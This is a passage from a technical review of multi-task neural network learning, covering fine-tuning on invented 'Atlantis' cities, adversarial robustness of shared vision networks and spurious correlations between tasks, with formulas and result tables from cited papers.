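Training on extra tasks may not be the only way to get more general features. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the main network's activations, and penalised the main network when its activations were hard to compress. On a modular division problem, the main network generalised in about one-twelfth as many training steps with this penalty as without it. They have yet to show whether such networks also absorb new information more easily.

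### Adding Atlantis

Park tested how well a multi-task network absorbs new information by inventing Atlantis, a set of 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Park fine-tuned the seven-task network, which had the clear world map, on 100,000 lines from one task, each involving at least one Atlantis city. To limit forgetting, Park also included 20,000 of the original lines and a small set of examples from every task. The new cities changed none of the old answers, so the new facts didn't contradict anything the network had learned.

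If the network answers every question from one shared map, learning where a city lies from its angles should also let it answer questions about that city's distances. Park scored each task from 0 (no better on Atlantis than before fine-tuning) to 1 (as good as on ordinary cities). For numerical answers the score is

$$\frac{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{after}})}{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{ordinary}})},$$

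where each $e$ is an average error. If the error on Atlantis falls from 1,000 to 100 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the score is 0.5.

Fine-tuning on angles improved the Atlantis answers for all seven tasks, while fine-tuning on distances improved only the distance answers. In general, one task's data helped another more when the single-task networks for those two tasks had a high CKA. This is puzzling because the CKA compared separate networks, while the network Park fine-tuned had learned all the tasks together.

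Park then fine-tuned on two tasks at once, trying all 21 pairs. The prediction was that each pair would do as well as the better of its two members, a rule Park calls the best-teacher model:

$$\text{Imp}_i(D_j\cup D_k)=\max\big(\text{Imp}_i(D_j),\,\text{Imp}_i(D_k)\big).$$

Here $\text{Imp}_i(D_j)$ is the score on task $i$ after fine-tuning on data from task $j$. As an invented example, if angle data alone brings the compass task's score to 0.8 and distance data alone brings it to 0.1, the predicted score after fine-tuning on both is 0.8. This prediction seems likely to hold, because the combined data still contains every angle example.

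It failed for pairs that included distance. These pairs tended to score below the better single task, and every pair with a marked drop across tasks included distance. In those cases, adding correct, consistent data about the new cities made the network worse at using them.

The representations show a similar split. Park trained a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the Atlantis cities. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning data included the distance task than when it didn't. A network that had Atlantis in its original training data placed those cities as accurately as any others, so the position of Atlantis wasn't the cause. A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same harm, so a shortage of capacity doesn't seem to be the cause either.

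Park calls distance a divergent task, meaning that its representation has a low CKA with those of the other tasks when each task trains alone. Distance is the only one of the seven tasks that Park classes as divergent, so some other property of it could be responsible. Park describes the evidence as correlational and doesn't claim that raising a task's CKA would improve fine-tuning.

The networks were also tiny by current standards and shared one architecture, which may matter. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2026) trained small networks on tasks that each combined a feature to judge with a finger to respond with, then tested them on new combinations. With three training tasks, all the designs got about a quarter of the answers right. With six, a plain network reached 49%, while networks with added attention layers reached between 66%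 and 95%.

### Why a clear map may not update cleanly

Park proposes that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in "hidden spaces", directions in the representation that the distance calculation uses and the other tasks ignore. To see how this could happen, suppose a network represents each city with two numbers, $p$ and $q$. The angle task uses $p$, and the distance task uses $p+3q$. Every old city has $q=0$, so both tasks get the same value and the representation looks like a one-dimensional map.

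We now add a city whose correct position is 10, start it at $p=q=0$, and let fine-tuning change only these two numbers. The squared error for distance has a gradient proportional to $(1,3)$, so $q$ moves three times as fast as $p$. Training stops at $p=1$ and $q=3$, where $p+3q=10$ and the distance error is zero. The angle task and any probe fitted to the old cities use $p=1$, so both place the new city at 1 instead of 10. Fine-tuning on angles would have moved only $p$, to 10, and made the answers to both tasks correct.

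No test on the old cities could have revealed the problem, because $q$ was zero for all of them. Park similarly distinguishes the forward pass, in which a network computes its answers, from the backward pass, in which training adjusts it. A network can use one shared map to answer questions, and training can still put a correction outside that map. The toy example explains why what the network learns from distance training doesn't spread, but not why distance training does harm when combined with other tasks. In the example, training on angles and distances together would eventually reach $p=10$ and $q=0$, which is right for both. Park hasn't identified what causes the extra harm.

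If larger models behave similarly, correcting one after deployment is harder than it looks. A hospital might fine-tune an assistant on questions and answers saying that a drug is unsafe for patients with kidney disease. The assistant could then answer such questions correctly and still include the drug in a treatment plan for one of these patients. Engineers therefore need to test a correction on tasks absent from the correction data, and to repeat those tests whenever they add more data, even if all of it is accurate. They also need to check for the opposite failure, because fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change how a language model behaves on unrelated ones.

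Including the new facts in the original training worked for Atlantis, but retraining a large model for each correction would be very expensive. Developers could instead put the fact in the prompt. Park notes that language models generally use new knowledge better this way than after fine-tuning, but the fact has to be in the prompt every time.

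## Adversarial attacks on vision networks with several tasks

An adversarial attack changes the input image and leaves the network as it is. Mao, Gupta and colleagues claimed in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that networks are vulnerable to such attacks partly because engineers train them on too few tasks. If so, adding depth estimation to a driving network should make its other outputs harder to attack, with little extra work.

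### How averaging can weaken an attack

An attacker uses the gradient $r$ of the loss with respect to the image, not the parameters. Each entry of $r$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases, so a small change $\delta$ to the image raises the loss by about $\langle r,\delta\rangle$.

Suppose an image has three pixels and $r=(2,-1,2)$. Under an $L_2$ limit, where the whole change has length at most $\epsilon$, the best attack moves along $r$ and raises the loss by $\epsilon\|r\|=3\epsilon$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, where each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, the best attack raises the loss by $\epsilon(2+1+2)=5\epsilon$. A real photograph has hundreds of thousands of entries, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

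Now suppose the attacker wants to raise the average loss of $M$ tasks. The gradient that matters is the average of the task gradients,

$$R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i .$$

Let each task's gradient have mean squared length $\sigma^2$, and let each pair of gradients have an average inner product of $c\,\sigma^2$, where $c$ is their correlation. Multiplying out $\|R\|^2$ gives $M$ terms of the first kind and $M(M-1)$ of the second:

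$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)c\,\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}.$$

The typical size of the joint gradient is therefore $\sqrt{(1+(M-1)c)/M}$ times that of a single task's gradient. With four tasks, this factor is 0.5 if the gradients are uncorrelated, 0.79 if $c=0.5$ and 1 if $c=1$.

Mao and colleagues state the same result with a separate covariance for each pair of tasks:

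$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac{2}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i}\frac{\text{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\text{Cov}(r_i,r_i)}}{M}} .$$

There are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so if every ratio equals $c$, the sum contributes $\frac{2}{M}\cdot\frac{M(M-1)}{2}\,c=(M-1)c$, as above. They also assume that the gradients average to zero because training has converged. Convergence makes the gradient with respect to the parameters vanish, but it doesn't imply anything about the gradient with respect to the image. The formula still holds if we define $c$ through inner products.

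Mao and colleagues conclude that with infinitely many uncorrelated tasks, no perturbation could fool them all. Correlation between tasks limits the benefit, because the factor can't fall below $\sqrt{c}$ however many tasks there are. At $c=0.5$, going from four tasks to a hundred lowers it only from 0.79 to 0.71.

The factor also describes the average damage per task, not the total. If four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the joint attack raises each task's loss half as much as an attack on that task alone would. Because it raises all four losses, the total damage is twice that of a single-task attack. An attacker who cares only about steering can simply follow the steering gradient. Averaging gives no protection against that attack, so any benefit must come from changes that joint training makes to the network itself.

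### What Mao and colleagues measured

They trained networks on street scenes from Cityscapes and indoor scenes from Taskonomy. The Cityscapes networks learned up to three tasks: segmentation (labelling each pixel by the kind of object it belongs to), depth estimation and reconstructing the input image. The Taskonomy networks learned up to 11. Most of their attacks were versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps while keeping every pixel within a set distance of its original value. They used distances from 1 to 16 brightness levels out of 255.

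When an attack targeted all tasks at once on Cityscapes, the segmentation score (overlap with the correct regions, out of 100) was 15.75 for a single-task network, 16.01 with depth added and 16.36 with all three tasks. The depth error fell from 6.81 to 6.08 with segmentation added, and to 5.81 with all three. The gains on Taskonomy were larger, up to 7 points for segmentation. This comparison favours the shared network, though, because its attacker has to divide one perturbation among several tasks, while the single-task network's attacker can aim the whole perturbation at one output.

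Attacks on one task are the fairer test of whether extra tasks improve the features. Adding a task helped slightly, but the attacks still ruined both the segmentation and depth outputs. On Cityscapes, with a limit of 4 brightness levels and 100 steps, the attack cut a single-task network's segmentation score from 48.58 to 10.15. With reconstruction as an extra task, the score fell from 49.61 to 11.22. For depth, adding segmentation reduced the error under attack from 10.8 to 9.69, compared with about 1.8 on clean images.

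On Taskonomy, Mao and colleagues trained 110 networks, one for each combination of a main task and an extra task. Under attacks on the main task, 90 did better than a network trained on that task alone, and the average improvement over all 110 was 10.23%. Adding segmentation cut the error under attack on one depth task by 59%, while adding a shading task raised it on another by 17%.

The count is probably inflated, because their supplement says that for each pair they tried two weights for the extra task, 0.1 and 0.01, and kept whichever gave the more robust network. If extra tasks had no effect, the better of two attempts would still beat a single baseline by chance two times in three, or in about 73 of 110 cases. The observed 90 is higher, but the 110 comparisons share just 11 baselines, so a few baselines that happened to be weak could account for many of the extra wins.

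### The re-examination

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the study on a larger scale in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*. They trained 935 multi-task networks on the same 11 Taskonomy tasks and varied the type and size of the limit on the attack, the network's architecture and the length of training. They left out Cityscapes because earlier work had found that networks trained on such segmentation datasets are vulnerable even to single-task attacks.

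The benefit held under $L_2$ limits, the kind the theorem covers. It became unreliable under $L_\infty$ limits and for any attack larger than 4 brightness levels. Among larger networks, those built on ResNet50 and ResNet152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

The type of limit can't fully explain the disagreement, because Mao and colleagues also used $L_\infty$ limits. But their tests of task pairs allowed changes of 4 levels and gave the extra task a small, selected weight, while Ghamizi and colleagues normally allowed 8 levels and weighted the tasks equally. A larger limit may matter because, according to the averaging argument, extra tasks only weaken an attack. If 2 levels are enough to ruin an output, an attacker allowed 8 can still ruin it after losing half the effect.

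The table shows their results for five tasks under attacks on one task. Each figure is the average increase in error as a multiple of the error on clean images, so 5 means the error became six times as large. The ranges cover the four possible partner tasks. Auto-PGD is a stronger attack that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Attacked task | PGD, trained alone | PGD, with a partner | Auto-PGD, trained alone | Auto-PGD, with a partner |
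|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Depth (along the camera's axis) | 5.61 | 5.28–6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50–24.98 |
| Depth (straight-line distance) | 6.40 | 5.93–8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08–26.00 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43–9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99–17.76 |
| Edges | 22.57 | 12.93–19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4–171.8 |

Ghamizi and colleagues write that no single-task network was more vulnerable than the multi-task ones under $L_\infty$ attacks, but these figures contradict that. Adding a partner task reduced vulnerability in 11 of the 20 pairs under PGD and in 9 of 20 under Auto-PGD, so the benefit is unreliable. Surface normals (the directions that surfaces face) benefited from every partner under both attacks. Edge detection seemed to benefit from every partner under PGD, but the stronger Auto-PGD attack reversed the result for all four.

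The relative increase in error can mislead, because a network with a large error on clean images can have a small relative increase and still produce worse outputs under attack. Segmentation error also can't exceed 1, so once an attack has made nearly all the labels wrong, the remaining differences between networks mean little.

### Vulnerable tasks, weights and stronger attacks

Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of each task matters more than the number of tasks. With equal weights, they prove that adding a task to the attacked set increases overall vulnerability by at most about

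$$\epsilon\left(\mathbb{E}\|r_{N+1}\|+\max_{i\le N}\mathbb{E}\|r_i\|\right),$$

where $r_{N+1}$ is the new task's gradient. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the bound. But as an upper limit, it shows only that an added task could do harm, not that it will.

The harm can arise when the added task's gradient is much larger than the others. Three perpendicular gradients of length 1 have an average of length $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. Adding a fourth of length 1 reduces this to 0.5, as the averaging argument predicts, but adding a fourth of length 4 raises it to $\sqrt{3+16}/4\approx1.09$. The derivation above excluded this case by assuming equally large gradients. Mao and colleagues had themselves seen an example on Taskonomy, where adding tasks generally shrank the joint gradient but adding depth enlarged it. They attributed this to the wide range of depth values.

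Ghamizi and colleagues took a network trained on five tasks and added the tasks to the attack one at a time. Vulnerability often rose, and in the four sequences they present, most of the increase came when they added segmentation.

If some tasks dominate the joint loss, an engineer might give them less weight in training. This appeared to work well against ordinary PGD. For the first depth task, trained with segmentation, tuned weights reduced vulnerability from 5.74 to 1.25. Against Auto-PGD, however, vulnerability was 17.17 with equal weights and 18.27 with tuned weights. The tuned weights had made the gradients less useful to a simple attack without removing the perturbations that cause errors, an effect known as gradient masking. A second attack, which Ghamizi and colleagues designed to rebalance the tasks as it runs, also removed the advantage.

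The benefit of choosing a good partner task held up better. Under Auto-PGD with equal weights, four of the five tasks had at least one partner that made them less vulnerable, although the difference for segmentation was tiny. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest searching for good partners on a small network first, because vulnerability on ResNet18 correlated strongly with vulnerability on ResNet50 (0.94).

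A follow-up by the same group, *GAT* (2023), combines selected extra tasks with adversarial training on attacked images. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it raised the AUC under attack from 50%, no better than guessing, to 83%. This supports using extra tasks alongside a defence designed for attacks. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Task Representation Learning* gives a theoretical reason to expect that adversarial training on diverse tasks can produce a trunk that helps protect a later task with little data. The paper's bounds assume that a linear head is enough for each task.

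### A shared trunk gives an attack a common target

If a perturbation changes the shared representation, every head receives the changed version. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023) measured how much attacks on one task carry over to others in networks with different amounts of sharing. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, more sharing increased this carry-over by a factor of 23 when the attack targeted segmentation, 1.875 when it targeted depth and 3.12 when it targeted surface normals. Sharing can therefore raise the correlation $c$ that limits the averaging argument.

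Separate networks can have the same weakness if they are built alike. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked 11 networks that either detect or segment objects in driving images, changing pixels by at most 16 brightness levels. An attack on one detector with a ResNet50 trunk cut that detector's score from 30.2 to 0.18. The same images cut the score of a segmentation network with a similar trunk from 19.8 to 1.5, although the attack did not use that network's gradients. The score of a detector with a different kind of trunk fell less, from 31.8 to 17.0. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate trunks of different designs may be more secure than one shared trunk, though they didn't test a shared one.

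They also attacked a detector and a segmentation network together. The detector's score fell from 29.8 to 0.12 and the segmentation network's from 19.8 to 0.37, almost as low as when each network was attacked separately. At this attack strength, requiring the attacker to fool both networks at once gave almost no protection.

Using several tasks can still help expose an attack. Chen and colleagues measured how often the two networks agreed on the locations and labels of objects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.91 on clean images but 0.34 under the joint attack, because the networks made different mistakes. An attack that also tried to make the outputs agree raised this to 0.52, but it was slightly less effective, with the scores recovering to 1.2 and 2.7.

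For the best pairs of networks, this check distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.999 when the attacker targeted only one network. Against attacks that put heavy weight on agreement, the AUC was still 0.95, though Chen and colleagues think the attack's design could be improved. A warning doesn't restore the correct outputs, so the car still needs a safe way to respond when its vision fails.

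The way training combines the task losses may also affect robustness. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) compares several methods on small images of two or three handwritten digits, and finds that the ones it proposes keep more accuracy under attack than existing ones. The attack takes only one step, though, so the result needs a stronger test, like Auto-PGD, against which the tuned weights failed.

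### Fog and noise are a different test

The averaging argument applies only to perturbations that follow the gradient, which noise does not do. In an image with 100,000 pixel values, a change of fixed length in a random direction typically moves the loss $1/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 1/316, as much as the worst change of the same length. Noise and weather harm performance because they change images far more than an attacker is allowed to.

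In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) tested whether multi-task features are more robust to image corruption. They trained networks on clean images, froze the trunks, and retrained the heads on images with added noise, blur or weather effects. This tests whether the trunk's features remain usable, but not how well a network handles a type of corruption that was absent from its training.

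The reported benefit for depth estimation on Cityscapes is slight and depends on the measure. The experiments covered two architectures, each with six ways of combining the task losses, and compared how much performance under attack declined from its level on clean images. Multi-task networks declined less in 9 of the 12 comparisons when the measure was depth error relative to the true distance, but in only 3 of 12 when it was absolute depth error. For segmentation overlap, they declined less in 1 of 12.

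Measuring the decline can also favor a network that was worse to begin with. In the final scores on corrupted images, the DeepLabV3 architecture had a lower relative depth error when trained on depth alone (98.97) than in any of its six multi-task versions (99.67 to 105.46). On the indoor images of NYUv2, multi-task features were mostly more robust with DeepLabV3 and less robust with the other architecture, SegNet. Elich and colleagues found no type of corruption for which sharing consistently helped.

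Shaffee and Reda (2026), in *RobuMTL*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use by adding simulated rain, snow, fog, noise and blur to everyday photographs. They compared four separate networks with one shared network, and trained each kind either on clean images alone or on clean and corrupted images together. Higher numbers in the table are better, except for surface normals, where the number measures error.

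| Training images | Networks | Segmentation | Salient objects | Human body parts | Surface normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Separate | 52.90 | 58.09 | 48.45 | 20.69 |
| Clean | Shared | 52.59 | 56.02 | 47.59 | 20.97 |
| Clean and corrupted | Separate | 61.61 | 61.97 | 53.78 | 18.97 |
| Clean and corrupted | Shared | 58.56 | 61.40 | 52.33 | 19.35 |

The shared network was slightly worse on every task in both comparisons, though it needed only about a quarter of the parameters. Training on corrupted images made a bigger difference than sharing did. For example, it raised the shared network's segmentation score by 6 points.

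The exception was rain combined with fog, where the separate surface-normal network failed badly, with an error of 105.9, compared with 23.03 for a shared network with small added modules. The shared network was slightly worse than separate networks at segmentation and salient objects, and slightly better at body parts. Shaffee and Reda's system did better than both by detecting the type of corruption and switching to modules trained for it. None of these tests covers cases in which a correlation in the labels stops holding without any attacker or bad weather.

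### Too few tasks?

The evidence supports a narrow version of Mao and colleagues' claim. When the allowed change to the image is small and the tasks' gradients differ, a perturbation that targets several tasks at once usually damages each one less than a perturbation that targets only that task. Training on extra tasks sometimes also makes a single output harder to attack, but which tasks help depends on the network and the attack.

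The claim that too few tasks are an important cause of vulnerability has much weaker support, even in the original experiments. Mao and colleagues tested segmentation on Cityscapes with Houdini, an attack aimed at the segmentation score. The single-task network scored 5.04 under this attack, and an extra task raised that to 6.24. Adversarial training alone raised it to 17.05, and the best combination of the two reached 19.45. That network scored 43.27 on clean images, so the attack still cut its score by more than half.

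## Spurious correlations: when one task's shortcut reaches another

A network can fail on clear, unaltered images because a correlation in its training data no longer holds. Sharing features across tasks can affect this, because one task may need a feature that another should ignore.

Suppose the driving network has one head that reports whether the road has two lanes and another that reports whether there is a guard rail. In 90% of the training images the two labels agree, because most two-lane roads have rails and most one-lane roads don't. The trunk has to encode rails for the rail task, so the lane head can use that feature too. If it uses only that feature, it gets 90% of the training images right. In a region where half the roads of each kind have rails, the labels agree only half the time, and the lane head's accuracy falls to 50%.

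This weakness is hard to see in the average accuracy, even on the training data. The head is wrong on every image where the labels disagree and right on all the others. Researchers therefore often split the data into groups, such as one-lane roads with rails, and report the lowest group accuracy, which here is 0%.

Whether training produces such a head depends on how useful the lane markings are. Suppose the paint is worn, so the markings give the right answer in only 80% of images, and their errors are independent of the rail's. The best head weighs each cue by its log-odds, which are $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.4$ for the markings and $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ for the rail, so it follows the rail whenever the two disagree. A head that used only the markings would score 80% in both regions, but training favors the head that follows the rail because it scores 90% on the training images.

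If the markings were right 95% of the time, their log-odds would be 2.9, and the best head would follow them and score 95% in both regions. Extra tasks can therefore increase or reduce reliance on the shortcut. A guard-rail task makes the shortcut easier to read, while a task such as locating the painted lines could make the markings more reliable.

### Do shared networks rely more on the wrong features?

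Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, make the main case that sharing does harm. They analyse two labels, $Y_a$ and $Y_b$, that are each +1 or −1 and agree with probability $m$. Each label has its own feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $Y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For a single number per feature, the best prediction of $Y_a$ has log-odds

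$$\frac{2\mu_aF_a}{\sigma_a^2}+\ln\frac{m\,e^{s}+(1-m)\,e^{-s}}{(1-m)\,e^{s}+m\,e^{-s}},\qquad s=\frac{\mu_bF_b}{\sigma_b^2}.$$

When $m=0.5$, the last term is zero, so the best classifier ignores $F_b$. When $m=0.9$, the term can reach $\pm\ln 9\approx\pm2.2$, the same weight the guard rail had. Hu and colleagues also show that a classifier trained on limited data gives $F_b$ some weight even at $m=0.5$, because it fits noise.

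The formula explains why the shortcut is attractive, but not why sharing would make the problem worse, because it applies to any classifier with access to both features, and a network trained on $Y_a$ alone receives the same images. The paper's explanation is that a single-task network can drop $F_b$ from its representation, whereas a shared trunk has to keep it for the other task.

They tested this on two artificial datasets where they knew which features determined each label. In one of them, Multi-MNIST, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and identifying each digit is a separate task. The pairs of digits in the training images never appear in the test images, so a network that uses the left digit to guess the right one will make mistakes on the test. The researchers measured how strongly each network's output responds to small changes in each feature. The spurious score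 is the share of that response due to features irrelevant to the task.

| Dataset | Network | Training accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM (generated numbers) | Single-task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 0.128 |
| Multi-SEM (generated numbers) | Multi-task | 93.6% | 88.2% | 0.246 |
| Multi-MNIST | Single-task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 0.261 |
| Multi-MNIST | Multi-task | 98.7% | 84.6% | 0.328 |

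The multi-task networks fitted the training data slightly better, so conflict between the tasks' gradients doesn't explain why they did worse after the shift. The single-task networks also used irrelevant features, but to a lesser degree.

When the number of tasks rose from two to eight, multi-task accuracy fell from 84.6% to 71.9%, and single-task accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.7%. Much of the decline therefore occurs without any sharing between tasks, although the gap between the two kinds of network grew from 2.8 points to 7.8. The paper labels this dataset Multi-SEM, but the two-task figures are those of Multi-MNIST.

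### Penalising features that help only sometimes

To fix the problem, Hu and colleagues replace the single trunk with several modules $\Phi_i$, usually eight, and give each task its own weight on each module:

$$\hat y_t=f_t\Big(\sum_i A_{t,i}\,\Phi_i(x)\Big),\qquad 0\le A_{t,i}\le1.$$

If one module encodes rails and another encodes markings, setting one weight to zero stops the road-type task from using rails. Training penalises correlations between modules so that each encodes something different. It also pushes most of the weights towards zero while keeping all the modules in use.

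Their last penalty compares two sets of data in which the links between labels may differ. For each weight, it takes the gradient of the task's loss on each set and penalises the variance of the two gradients. Suppose more weight on the rail module lowers the road-type loss on one set (a gradient of −0.4) but raises it on the other (+0.2). The mean is −0.1 and each gradient is 0.3 away from it, so the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. For a markings module with a gradient of −0.3 on both sets, the penalty is zero.

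The two sets were the training and validation data, so the method needs labelled data in which the shortcut has already weakened. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also trained the competing methods on the validation data.

They then split five datasets so that the training, validation and test data differed. The table gives each method's average improvement on the test data over a plain multi-task network.

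| Dataset | What differs between the splits | Separate networks | Multi-task with all penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-MNIST | Pairs of digits | +3.3% | +8.1% |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | Date of the rating | +0.2% | +1.1% |
| Taskonomy | Building | −2.5% | +7.1% |
| Cityscapes | City | −2.4% | +2.8% |
| NYUv2 | Type of scene | −12.2% | +8.2% |

The penalties gave an average gain of 5.5%, which fell to 3.0% without the penalty on gradient variance. Two existing methods that only reduce conflict between task gradients gained 3.5% each.

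The change is visible in MovieLens, where each task predicts ratings for one genre, partly from the words in film titles. In the plain network, a module used for children's films responded to "strip" and "die", possibly because both words often occur with "club", which also appears in some children's titles. With the penalties, the module for children's films responded to words such as "Alice" and "Jungle".

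The results for separate networks weaken the case against sharing. Plain multi-task training beat separate networks on Taskonomy, Cityscapes and NYUv2, even though the test data had shifted. The difference on MovieLens was negligible, with the multi-task network slightly ahead in the paper's detailed figures. Sharing clearly hurt only on Multi-MNIST, where the researchers had deliberately broken the link between the labels. NYUv2 has only 1,449 images, so the extra labels may have helped more there than any shortcut hurt. Splitting data by building or city also changes many things at once, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that existing datasets don't record how the links between tasks change.

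### Hidden causes that link the labels

Two labels can be linked by something that the image doesn't show. Makino, Geras and Cho (2022), in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*, imagine two tasks, detecting hats and detecting scarves in indoor photographs. The season affects whether people wear either one, but doesn't otherwise affect the photographs. A network's estimate that someone is wearing a hat then partly reflects how often hats and scarves appeared together in the training photographs.

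Their remedy requires no retraining. It chooses the hat label $y$ and the scarf label $y'$ together, by maximising

$$\frac{p(y\mid x)\;p(y'\mid x)}{p(y,y')^{\alpha}},$$

where $p(y,y')$ is how common the combination was in training and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that 45% of people in the training data wore both, 45% wore neither, and 5% wore each item alone. For a new photograph with a clear scarf and a blurred head, the network gives a 95% chance of a scarf and a 70% chance of a hat. With $\alpha=0$ the answer is "hat and scarf". With $\alpha=1$, that combination scores $0.95\times0.7/0.45\approx1.5$ and "scarf only" scores $0.95\times0.3/0.05=5.7$, so the answer changes. The switch happens at $\alpha\approx0.39$.

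A high $\alpha$ helps if the season has changed but lowers accuracy if it hasn't, because hats then still tend to accompany scarves. Makino and colleagues measured this trade-off on photographs of people and on Taskonomy, simulating shifts by giving some test images more weight than others. The more a shift changed which label combinations were common, the higher the best $\alpha$ tended to be. Detecting long sleeves, with hats as the other task, was an exception.

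The main results use the best $\alpha$ for each shift, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance. A more practical rule is to choose the largest $\alpha$ with an acceptable drop in performance on familiar data. For detecting long hair, with hats as the other task, this rule improved accuracy by roughly 20% under the most severe shift. Both the method and the simulation assume that images with the same labels look the same before and after the shift, so the tests couldn't show what happens when that assumption is false.

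Two separately trained networks with no shared parameters showed a similar pattern. This agrees with the formula above, in which a link between labels can mislead a network whether or not the tasks share a trunk.

### Learning from 228 exceptions

There is also evidence that extra tasks can reduce reliance on a shortcut. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines BERT and RoBERTa, two language models already trained on large amounts of text. One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the 364,000 training pairs, questions made of the same words nearly always mean the same thing, so a model can succeed by comparing words. A test set called PAWS breaks this shortcut with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Another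 test set, HANS, does something similar for the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another.

The researchers compared training on the target task alone with training that added related datasets, each with its own head.

| Model | Test | Target task alone | With extra datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| BERT | PAWS | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa | HANS | 74.1% | 72.8% |
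| RoBERTa | PAWS | 42.6% | 51.7% |

RoBERTa's drop on HANS isn't statistically significant, but the three gains are. Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by at most a point. Even the better model still got only about half of the PAWS examples right.

Tu and colleagues tested whether the extra datasets help because they contain examples that contradict the shortcut. They removed such examples and retrained BERT. Removing 228 of them from the target task's own data cut BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% it reached without extra datasets. Removing 228 random pairs instead left it at 44.3%. Removing 727 contradicting examples from one of the extra datasets also left it at 44.3%, about the same as removing 727 random ones (45.0%).

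Most of the gain thus depended on 0.06% of the target data. The extra tasks helped the model learn from exceptions already in the data but couldn't replace them. Tu and colleagues conclude that neither pretraining nor multi-task learning lets these models extrapolate to patterns absent from the target data.

### Limiting what the heads can use

A trunk may encode the right feature for one task while the head for another task still uses the shortcut. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Learning with Self-Supervised Objectives can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, a 2023 workshop paper, try to prevent this by limiting the capacity of the shared representation. They add a task that needs no new labels, in which the network fills in hidden words in a text or hidden patches of an image. They also add an L1 penalty, which pushes many of the activations that feed the heads towards zero. The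 table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Training method | CivilComments (toxic comments) | MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.3% | 67.6% | 85.4% |
| Extra task and L1 penalty | 68.2% | 69.7% | 87.5% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | 78.0% | 93.9% |

Group DRO trains directly on the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data. The other methods in the table used group labels only to choose between versions of a model.

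The extra task didn't always help by itself. On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds against land and water backgrounds, it gave 85.3%, while the L1 penalty alone gave 86.4%. On a smaller version of CivilComments, the extra task raised the worst-group figure from 67.4% to 68.5%, and adding the penalty raised it to 69.4%. When Kulkarni and colleagues chose models for CivilComments without group labels, the extra task alone reached 58.3% and the combination 53.7%. Results often varied across the five repeats of each experiment by more than these differences, so the evidence for the combination is modest.

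*Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) explains why the choice of extra task matters. In its linear example, a classifier relies more on the less noisy of two features, even if that feature is spurious. When the spurious feature is the less noisy one, a task of reconstructing the input gives more weight to the other feature. This helps only if the extra task has enough weight in training to influence the network, but not so much that the network fails to learn the main task. The argument might not apply to photographs that are mostly background, because reconstruction could then favour the background.

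Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, penalise the heads directly. Their penalty is

$$\alpha\,\overline{|\phi|}+\beta H,\qquad H=-\sum_m q_m\ln q_m,$$

where $\overline{|\phi|}$ is the average size of the heads' weights and $q_m$ is feature $m$'s share of the total weight across tasks. The $\alpha$ term encourages each head to use few features. The $\beta$ term encourages different heads to use the same ones where possible: $H$ is 1.39 if four features have equal shares and 0.69 if only two do. In each round, the method fits the heads on some examples and then adjusts the trunk so that those heads work on others.

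On artificial images, the researchers could check whether individual features matched true properties such as an object's size or position. The match scored 27.8 out of 100 without the penalties, 71.9 with the $\alpha$ term and 98.8 with both. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 52% to 73% for landbirds on water and from 68.5% to 85% for waterbirds on land, with small gains for birds on their usual backgrounds. On tumour images from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 74.1%, with no loss on familiar hospitals. The Waterbirds and tumour comparisons are with ordinary training, so they don't separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of training on many tasks.

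### CORE-MTL and the coloured streets

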